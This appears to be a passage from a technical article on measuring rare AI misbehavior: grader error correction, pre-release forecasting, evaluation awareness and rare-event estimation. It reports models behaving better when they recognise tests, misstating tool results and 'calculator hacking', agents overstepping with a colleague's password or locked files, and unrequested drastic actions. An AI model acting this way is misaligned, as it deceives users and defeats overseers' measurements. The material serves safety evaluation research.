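These calculations assume that conversations are independent, but conversations from the same user may not be. Someone who asks about the same unusual drug every evening may get the same wrong answer every time. If one user's automated script produced all 20 harmful conversations in a sample, the evaluators have learned about only that user, and another sample might contain no harmful conversations.

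Prompts that share a template cause the same problem. An evaluator might write 100 questions and repeat each with ten different drug names to get 1,000 prompts. If the model's mistakes depend on the wording and not the drug, the evaluator has only about 100 independent cases.

Statisticians measure the loss with a design effect. For groups of m cases whose outcomes have correlation ρ within a group, the design effect is

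1 + (m − 1) × ρ

and dividing the sample size by it gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. Suppose the 100,000 conversations come from 10,000 users with ten each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, so the sample is worth about 36,000 independent conversations. The interval widens from 0.012%–0.031% to roughly 0.008%–0.041%.

Real tests can lose even more. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the test was only as precise as one with about a ninth as many independent questions. The correction nearly doubled the standard error on a test that repeats the same mathematics problems in many languages, but raised it by only 10% on another reading test. The the size of the correction can't be predicted from the number of questions alone.

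One remedy is the cluster bootstrap, which *evalci* includes. The software draws whole users or templates at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, and calculates the rate. It does this thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which users were in the sample. Sampling one conversation per user also removes the dependence, but it gives a user with one conversation as much influence as a user with a hundred, so the evaluator has to reweight.

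Several replies to the same prompt also form a group, and how much the extra replies help depends on why the model fails. Ten replies to a prompt give no more information than one if the chatbot always gets the same question wrong. For the chatbot that fails at random, averaging ten replies to each of 100,000 prompts gives about as much information as 850,000 separate conversations. Averaging the ten replies doesn't inflate the rate, but counting only the worst one does.

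### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Developers can't have people read 100,000 conversations for every test, so a model usually grades them. Suppose this grader flags 90% of harmful replies (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Its specificity, the share of harmless replies it passes, is then 99.9%.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 18 |
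| Harmless | 99,980 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 118 |

About 85% of the flags are false, and the flagged share of 0.118% is almost six times the true rate. Harmless conversations outnumber harmful ones by 5,000 to one, so a grader that seems excellent can be nearly useless for counting the harmful ones.

With known error rates, evaluators can work backwards. If Se is the sensitivity, Sp the specificity and p the flagged share, then

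p = Se × R + (1 − Sp) × (1 − R)

and solving for R gives

R = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For this grader, that is 0.00018 / 0.899, or 0.02%. Epidemiologists have used the formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. They estimate the two error rates from a calibration set, a smaller collection of replies that people have also labeled, and calculate an interval that allows for chance in both sets:

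Var(R) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − R)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + R² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of graded conversations, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of calibration replies that people labeled harmless and harmful. With 1,000 harmless replies in the calibration set, the standard error for the invented chatbot is about 0.11 percentage points, more than five times the rate itself. Even if the evaluators knew both error rates exactly, the number of false flags would vary by chance, and the corrected count would be 20, give or take 24.

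Medical researchers ran into this problem in a study of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. The raw share of positive tests was 1.5%, with an interval from 1.11% to 1.97%. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) reanalyzed the data using 371 samples to estimate the test's specificity, and all but one of the methods tried gave a corrected interval that included zero. The formula can also give a negative rate, which is impossible. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that this happens whenever the flagged share is below the false-positive rate.

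For a rare harm, people's time is better spent checking the flagged conversations. Reading all 118 would identify the 18 that are really harmful, so false positives would no longer affect the estimate. Dividing 18 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 20 harmful conversations again, with an interval of about 0.012% to 0.032% for the rate. The sensitivity itself is still hard to measure, because the sample has only two missed cases among nearly 100,000 unflagged conversations, and spot checks are unlikely to find them. Evaluators have to measure it on harmful replies they already know about, which may be easier to recognize than the ones the grader misses.

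Sensitivity can be very low in practice. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for agents that handle customers' transactions. It caught about a fifth of the defect patterns, and on one set of conversations it flagged nothing. A zero from such a grader sets no upper limit on the true rate, since a grader that never flags anything would also produce a zero.

A grader can be useful for finding cases but unsuitable for counting them. Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations for misuse, and *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 94% of the high-priority ones. Staff looking for dangerous users can start with the flagged conversations. But at that false-positive rate, a sample of 100,000 conversations would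 yield about 1,000 false flags, which would far outnumber the real cases of a behavior that occurs 20 times. The 78% also measures agreement with another classifier, so it doesn't account for harms that both miss.

Comparing models is harder still, because a grader may judge one model more accurately than another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when evaluators calibrate a grader on one model and reuse the correction for a second. In one comparison on biology questions, the corrected result favored the wrong model with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting a measure of grader quality called Youden's J (Se + Sp − 1) separately for each model. This is good advice when right and wrong answers are both common, but it isn't enough for rare harms. The invented grader has an excellent J of 0.899. If longer warnings in a new version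 of the model raised the grader's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.12%, J would barely change, but the corrected rate of harm would appear to double.

Evaluators can account for all these errors in a single interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, does this with 10,000 rounds of resampling. Each round resamples whole papers, draws new values for sensitivity and specificity from the calibration results, and applies the correction. An evaluation of a chatbot would resample users instead of papers.

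### Forecasting the rate before release

Williams and colleagues tested a way to estimate behavior rates for a model that has no users yet. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, then labeled that reply. Across the whole study, the team analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four ChatGPT models, from August 2025 to March 2026.

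They tracked 20 categories of behavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate, sexual content and help with violence. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they compared the simulated rates with the rates the same graders found after release.

The first two comparisons used models whose results were already known. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

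The team compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. For behaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%), while the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where they drew no failures from any of the models, although the real rate of extremist replies varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000.

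The 92% figure applies only to changes that turned out to be large, and a developer can't know beforehand which those will be. Over all 27 comparable cases, the simulation had a smaller advantage. It was right in 20, and the challenging prompts were right in 16.

The simulation also predicts the rate itself, which a collection of difficult prompts can't do directly. GPT-5.4 gave disallowed sexual content in reply to 6.7% of the challenging prompts on that subject, about 60 times its real rate of 0.11%. The simulation predicted 0.09%. Across 60 combinations of release and behavior, its forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The table shows three of the better forecasts for GPT-5.4 and three of the worse ones, as rates per 100,000 replies.

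| Behavior | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

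In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The forecast was 21 times too low, and it predicted a sharp fall when the rate tripled. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would have the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been too low by a factor of three.

That simple assumption did well overall. The team had predicted that the simulation would beat it on a score that penalizes a forecast for giving the real count a low probability. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was slightly ahead at first and fell behind when the team corrected a miscopied number, changing GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts from 74 to 267.7 per 100,000.

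The previous model's rates are hard to improve on as predictions because many behaviors hardly change from one model to the next. The simulation was closer to the real rate than the previous model's rate was for 8 of the 11 behaviors that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. A sensible developer would start from the previous model's rate and treat a large simulated change as a reason to investigate before release. The simulation was also more accurate than estimates from the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the results.

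To find out why forecasts failed, the team had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations. The users and the model were the same, so any difference from its real rate had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the production setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team has since fixed what it suspects was the main cause, a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves ChatGPT. Small technical differences like this can evidently cause larger errors than months of change in what users ask.

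Random conversations can also reveal behaviors that nobody thought to test for. The team later ran an automated search through simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found calculator hacking, which had first appeared in that model. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, of a fairly common behavior that the team already knew about.

### When the model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the measured rate will be too low. Let a be the share of test conversations that the model recognizes, u its rate of harm when it doesn't recognize a test and v its rate when it does. The measured rate is

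(1 − a) × u + a × v

Suppose the invented chatbot gives harmful replies to 2% of medication questions in ordinary use but to only 0.5% when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 80% of tests. The evaluators will measure a rate of about 0.8%. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval around 0.8% without bringing the estimate closer to 2%.

Traditional tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from a test. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of tests as tests, along with 5.38% of real conversations. Many of the clues were simple, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file named solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

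Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In real traffic, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test in 0.018% of conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests. In the simulated conversations, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their real-traffic values. Starting a simulation from a real conversation removes most of the clues that it is a test, because the user's messages come from a real person and any earlier replies come from a deployed model.

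Replaying old conversations can't test situations that users haven't yet created, so other researchers are trying to make invented situations more realistic. In Petri, a widely used testing tool, one model tests another by playing the user and the surroundings. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the first model drafted four versions of each move and revised them using criticism from a copy of the tested model. The copy then picked the version that looked most like real use.

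The measure of success was how often the tested model, shown one test transcript and one real one, picked the test as more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test half the time. The revisions raised this rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Running the tested model inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code, also helped, but the models could still usually spot the test.

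More realistic tests don't always find more misbehavior. The average score for concerning behavior rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 had refused blatantly harmful requests in the old tests but went along with harm embedded in routine work in the realistic ones. Many of GPT-5.5's bad scores had come from drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic tests rarely created the situations that led to them. An evaluator therefore can't correct for a test's lack of realism by adding a fixed amount to its score.

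Developers report models' awareness of being tested more often than they report its effect on behavior. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged from the model's internal activity that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audits, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the change in behavior. The objection is a good one, because 43% is at best an estimate of a in the formula, and correcting the measured rate also requires some idea of the gap between u and v.

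### What outsiders can measure

Only developers have access to their models' traffic, but public collections of conversations can partly replace it. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who were given free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues had each of three newer models write the final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts missed the real ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

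An estimate within a factor of two or three is useful to a researcher with no access to the company's records. It is precise enough to distinguish a behavior that occurs once in 1,000 replies from one that occurs once in 100,000, but not to show whether an update reduced a behavior by a fifth. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which helps a grader detect dishonesty. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for dishonest behaviors from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance. WildChat's users were talking to ChatGPT, so the method may work less well for other companies' models.

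Measuring coding agents requires different data. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) uses 100 sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of real coding sessions. Each session is cut partway through, and a model continues it as the user for up to three exchanges, steering toward one of three situations. In one, the agent's login fails while a colleague's password is in a nearby file. In another, the agent needs to change a locked file. In the third, the user only asks questions and never requests a change.

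A judge found these continued sessions about as realistic as the originals. The judge chose the continued sessions over other real sessions 42% of the time, the originals 43% of the time, and scenarios that a model had built from scratch 29% of the time. No agent stated outright that it was being tested in any of the 900 tests, though in five the agent seemed unsure.

Agents overstepped in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending on the situation and the model. These figures aren't behavior rates for ordinary coding, because the researchers created the tempting situation in every session. In real use, a colleague's password might be within reach in one session in ten or one in ten thousand.

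### When users or tools change

Every forecast from past conversations assumes that future users will ask for similar things. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a behavior often varied more from week to week under one model than it changed on average between that model and the next. Updates to the system prompt explain some of this variation, so users' requests may have changed less than the rates suggest. The team had sampled conversations from a long period and concluded that sampling from recent weeks might have been better.

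Developers can adjust for an expected change, such as more medication questions in flu season, by reweighting the old conversations. This works only for situations that already appear in the old data. If a company connects its chatbot to pharmacies so that it can order drugs, reweighting earlier conversations won't show how often it orders the wrong drug.

The new model can also change what users do next. Williams and colleagues regenerate only one reply, so they can't observe someone who trusts the new model more and starts asking it riskier questions. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. But the previous models were fairly similar, and a larger product change could affect users more.

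Agents are harder to replay because they act on things outside the conversation. Rerunning an untested agent on live systems could cause the harm being tested for, such as deleted files or leaked data. The team instead had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees' work with the company's coding agent, Codex. When the imitating model had little information, it fooled a model trying to detect the imitation only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the team supplied the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

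OpenAI could do this because it had the code and records for its own employees' sessions. It will often lack these for customers, whose agents work on private systems. For those agents, a developer can first release the product to a small random group of users, measure the rate there, and expand the release only if the rate is acceptable. This measures the rate with real users and real tools, but some of those users may be harmed before the developer has counted enough cases to tell whether the rate is acceptable.

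## How to estimate behaviors too rare to appear in a test

A behavior that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a test of a million, yet a service with 50 million conversations a day would produce about five cases daily. Few developers can afford a random sample large enough to detect such rare behaviors reliably. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a behavior's probability without waiting for it to occur. Some methods measure how close a model comes to the behavior and extrapolate from the trend. Others make the behavior more common and then correct the estimate for that increase.

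### Small chances and large numbers

If a behavior has probability p in each conversation and the conversations are independent, the chance that it occurs at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n

which is the pass@k formula with conversations in place of attempts. The expected number of cases is n × p. For a one-in-a-million behavior and a million conversations, the expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one case is only 63%, because some sets of a million contain two or three cases and others contain none.

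| Expected cases (n × p) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

The expected number of cases of the one-in-ten-million behavior in a million test conversations is 0.1, so evaluators have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. The hypothetical service has five expected cases a day, so the chance of at least one on any given day is 99.3%.

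If failures cluster, for example because one user keeps sending the same prompt, the expected number of failures stays the same but the chance of seeing at least one falls.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) argues that the safe use of AI agents depends on how often a catastrophic failure might happen rather than whether one can happen. An agent that deletes a company's database once in a billion runs may be tolerable with a thousand users but not with a billion. This argument is convincing for accidents, where failures happen by chance, but less so for misuse, where an attacker chooses the prompt and can keep trying.

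### What a test with no cases rules out

Suppose evaluators grade 3,000 conversations and find nothing harmful. The true rate could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a sample this size would come up empty only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/3,000, or 0.1%. By the rule of three, if n independent cases produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. (The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.) On a service with 50 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean 50,000 harmful conversations a day. To lower the limit to one in ten million, evaluators would need 30 million conversations without a failure.

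When Williams and colleagues simulated the release of GPT-5.4, they also predicted that no new kind of misbehavior would reach a detection threshold of about 0.003% in ChatGPT traffic. The rule of three gives that figure for 100,000 conversations. On the invented service, a behavior just below the threshold would occur almost 1,500 times a day.

The rule also assumes a perfect grader and independent cases. If the grader catches only a fifth of harmful replies, the upper limit on the harmful reply rate after 3,000 tests with none detected rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. If the 3,000 prompts come from 100 templates, and all prompts from the same template give the same result, the limit is about 3%.

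Measuring a tiny rate takes far more data than setting an upper limit on it. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million samples.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models differ much as the two versions of the medication chatbot did, and both receive prompts from a set of 1,000 equally common ones. The scattered model gives a harmful reply to each prompt 0.1% of the time. The concentrated model always gives a harmful reply to one prompt and never to the other 999. Both give harmful replies at an average rate of 0.1%. The table shows the chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

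| Who is asking | Scattered model | Concentrated model |
|---|---|---|
| A user who sends one random prompt | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| A user who sends 100 different prompts | 9.5% | 10% |
| An attacker who sends all 1,000 prompts once | 63% | 100% |
| An attacker who sends one chosen prompt 3,000 times | 95% | 100% for one prompt, 0% for the other 999 |

Ordinary users face almost the same risk from both models. The exception is someone who often sends the one bad prompt and gets a harmful reply every time.

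Which model is easier to exploit depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants one particular harmful answer can get it from the scattered model by repeating the request, but will almost always fail with the concentrated model. Someone who would accept any harmful answer will find the concentrated model's flaw in at most 1,000 tries and can then publish it for others to use. The developer can find the flaw in the same way and fix it. A limit on repeated requests would at least slow down an attacker using the scattered model.

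Evaluators who only want to find a failure should therefore spread a budget of 1,000 replies across as many prompts as possible. Sampling one reply to each prompt is certain to expose the concentrated model and has a 63% chance of exposing the scattered one. Sampling a hundred replies to each of ten random prompts has the same chance of exposing the scattered model but only a 1% chance of exposing the concentrated one. Once a failure turns up, evaluators can sample that prompt again to find out which kind of model it is.

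On school mathematics, real models' failures seem to be concentrated in particular versions of a problem. Kim and colleagues took word problems and varied the names and numbers to create about 100,000 versions of each. On one problem about a juggler, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. The other two models they tested had similar weak points. However, the team counted a failure only when the majority of several answers was wrong. This excludes most random slips, so failures in single replies would be more scattered.

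### Forecasting the worst prompt

Jones and colleagues use the p(x) of each test prompt to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. Besides worst-query risk (the largest p(x) among n prompts) and behavior frequency (the share of prompts whose p(x) exceeds a cut-off), they forecast aggregate risk, the chance of at least one harmful reply when the model answers each of n prompts once:

1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

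Over the 1,000 invented prompts, the scattered model has a worst-query risk of 0.1% but an aggregate risk of 63%. Aggregate risk can therefore be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. Jones and colleagues also found this in their experiments.

Their forecasts rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. They convert each prompt's p(x) to a score,

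ψ = −ln(−ln p(x))

and assume that, among the riskiest prompts, the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent of the highest p(x) by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest 1% of test prompts have a p(x) of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so the line predicts 10⁻² for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. A test with one reply per prompt would very probably have missed the behavior, but the line predicts that someone will eventually send a prompt that produces it one time in ten.

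To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the real value. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% were that close.

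A factor of ten is a wide margin, and some estimates were off by much more. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Many of these errors would not affect a decision, because the probabilities were so small that even a large multiple of them would be harmless. The average absolute error was under two percentage points.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the riskiest ten. Jones and colleagues see the 34% rate as a bias to correct, since an unbiased method would be too low half the time. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that erring on the high side may suit someone checking for a catastrophic failure but not someone who has to investigate every alarm.

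In most of these experiments, the team measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information, which they could calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling any replies. But a model can give the same information in many other words, so the figures understate the risk. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and counted any that contained a key term. The forecasts there were closer, off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and were right 75% of the time about whether the worst p(x) would exceed one half.

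The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's replies. These assumptions matter more than the method's margin of error. Both were true in the experiments, because one model wrote all the prompts from the same instructions. Pernice and Aranguri, who developed a different method, add that the straight line may reflect the mix of prompts more than anything about the model. The forecast can still be right if users send the same mix, but a developer has no reason to expect the line to hold for a different mix.

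### The same request 10,000 times

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided repeated sampling because it takes a lot of compute. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used it in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak, and drew 10,000 replies to each request. The table compares the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply with the share that got a harmful reply when the model always chose the most likely next word.

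| Model | Most likely reply | At least one of 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe in the first column, but the second shows that a patient user could get harmful replies to almost three times as many requests from Llama as from Phi-4. On these requests, the tested models resemble the scattered model more than the concentrated one, although p(x) varied enormously between requests.

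With 10,000 replies per request, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would put at least one false flag on 63% of requests. False flags can't be the main explanation for Llama's 74%, though, unless the grader made far more mistakes on some models than on others. Only 17.9% of requests got any flag for Olmo-3-7B, so false flags at the same rate would account for at most 17.9 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

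Small changes in wording mattered even more than repetition. Another model reworded 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and the rewordings were not designed to get past refusals. For one request, about spreading hostility to foreigners, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful reply was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the riskiest rewording. An even chance of getting a harmful reply would take more than 5 million tries with the original wording but only two or three with the riskiest one. A single prompt's p(x) is therefore a poor guide to how well a model resists harmful requests on the same topic.

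### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 replies to every prompt is too expensive for routine testing, and still too few for a behavior that occurs once in a million replies. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a statistical method for estimating rare events. They draw replies from a substitute model that misbehaves more often, and then give each harmful reply a weight to correct for how much more likely the substitute was to write it. With k replies, y₁ to yₖ, the estimate for a prompt x is

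p̂(x) = (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ | x) / Q(yᵢ | x)

P and Q are the probabilities that the real model and the substitute would write that exact reply, and h is 1 if the grader labels the reply harmful and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the real model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and the substitute does so half the time, with every harmful reply 5,000 times as likely from the substitute. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. A thousand replies from the substitute contain about 500 harmful ones, and

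(500 × 0.0002) / 1,000 = 0.0001

which is the real model's rate. The standard error is only about 3% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need ten million replies to be as precise, and a thousand direct replies would have a 90% chance of containing nothing harmful.

In practice, the reduction in replies is much smaller because the weights vary between replies, and a few large ones can dominate the total. Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies. The method also worked for flattering agreement and invented facts in response to innocent questions, and the reduction was largest where the behavior was rarest.

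The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but a single run can be badly wrong with no visible sign of the error. If half of the real model's harmful replies are of a kind that the substitute almost never writes, a thousand replies from the substitute would probably include none of them. The evaluators would then report half the true rate, and the weights they saw would look steady. If such a reply did appear, its huge weight would make the estimate far too high.

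The comparison with direct sampling can't detect this problem for the rarest behaviors. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which 10,000 direct replies contained nothing harmful, because those requests had no reference value. The method's accuracy is therefore well supported down to about one in 10,000. The one-in-8-million figure for the Llama request is an extrapolation, though direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful replies after far fewer samples.

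The team also used the estimates to predict the worst p(x) on prompts it had set aside, and the predictions were close. But it split the reworded prompts at random, so most of the prompts it set aside had near copies among the ones already measured. Predicting the risk of an unfamiliar request would be harder.

### Rarer events and larger savings

Several groups have since reported larger savings. Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a model complies with harmful requests by extending a trend from less safe versions of the model, which comply more often. Yang and colleagues train the substitute model specifically for the event whose probability they want to estimate. Kim and colleagues apply importance sampling to the prompts instead of the replies, gradually shifting their tests toward the numbers and names that cause mistakes.

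| Study | Models | Behavior | Largest reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five, up to about 14 billion parameters | Harmful replies, flattery, invented facts | 10 to 20 times |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Qwen 3 4B | Complying with harmful requests | 30 times |
| Kim and colleagues | Three, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Wrong answers to school mathematics | 156 times |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | Events with known probabilities, such as a particular word appearing | Over 800 times, on average |

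These savings are not comparable because the studies measured different things. Pernice and Aranguri tested how well their method could separate two groups of prompts, each of which the model had refused 100 times in a row. In 100,000 tries, the model complied at least once with the prompts in one group and never with those in the other. A method can rank prompts correctly and still give them all the wrong probability. Pernice and Aranguri also found that their method beat importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling used a ready-made substitute, while Angell and colleagues had tuned theirs to reduce the error.

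The 156-fold saving is for one mathematics problem, on which most of the mistakes involved a single number. Importance sampling works well there because it is clear where to concentrate the samples. Kim and colleagues also had to exclude combinations of problem and model in which they saw too few failures to check an estimate, although developers would most want the method for those cases.

Yang and colleagues studied the rarest behaviors, using more than 300 events as unlikely as one in a billion. They chose events whose true probability they could establish independently, so they could check even the smallest estimates. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, theirs doesn't need an example of the behavior to start from. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were on average within a factor of about 16 of the truth, which is precise enough to tell one in a million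 from one in a billion. However, GPT-2 Small is a 2019 model with about 120 million parameters, and the appearance of a word is much easier to define than harm.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used a method from statistical physics. A program repeatedly edits a reply to make it more unusual and tracks how unlikely it has become. They tried this on a tiny model that writes children's stories, to find out how often a story was very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tested the method on events rarer than one in 100,000, it found none.

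### Models that outsiders can't open

Most of these methods need the model's word probabilities or its weights, so only the developer can use them on a leading commercial system. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that needs only prompts and replies. The paper estimates how often a prompt triggers a runaway reply of 20,000 tokens or more, which is expensive but not dangerous.

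The method splits one rare event into several common ones. It starts with random prompts and keeps the tenth that produced the longest replies. It then makes small changes to those prompts, keeps the longest tenth again, and continues until enough replies pass 20,000 tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last group reached 20,000. The probability is the product of these shares:

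0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.03%

This estimate took 3,700 prompts. The same number of random prompts would have produced only one or two runaway replies, too few to be useful. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, gave runaway replies to about 1.3% of prompts from the same source.

Reply length suits this method because a reply of 8,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than a reply of 800 is. Many serious failures have no intermediate results to measure. An agent either deletes the database or doesn't, and the runs in which it doesn't may not show how close it came. To apply the method to these failures, evaluators would need a score that rises as the model gets closer to the harmful act.

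The estimates also depend heavily on the prompts. Eshra and colleagues generated theirs by turning random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small open model. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The prompts were so unlike normal use that a safety filter blocked 73% of them before Claude Sonnet 4.6 could answer. Eshra and colleagues rightly say that their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how often the failure occurs in real use.

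### Inputs that nobody has sampled

All of these methods estimate a probability for particular prompts, or for a particular source of prompts, so they share the main weakness of forecasts from past conversations: users may start sending something else. Let w be the share of traffic that is new in kind, R₁ the rate of harm on the old kind and R₂ the rate on the new. The overall rate is

(1 − w) × R₁ + w × R₂

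Suppose a developer has correctly estimated R₁ at one in a million. A new feature then adds a kind of request that makes up 0.1% of traffic, and the model fails on 1% of those requests. The overall rate rises to about 11 in a million, and more than 90% of failures come from requests the test did not include. A more precise estimate of R₁ would have done almost nothing to help the developer predict the new rate.

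Attackers, long conversations and agent runs all produce new inputs. Angell and colleagues tested only single requests, on models that don't reason before answering. They describe how to extend the method to conversations, but that requires a second model to imitate the user, and any mistakes it makes would carry over into the estimate.

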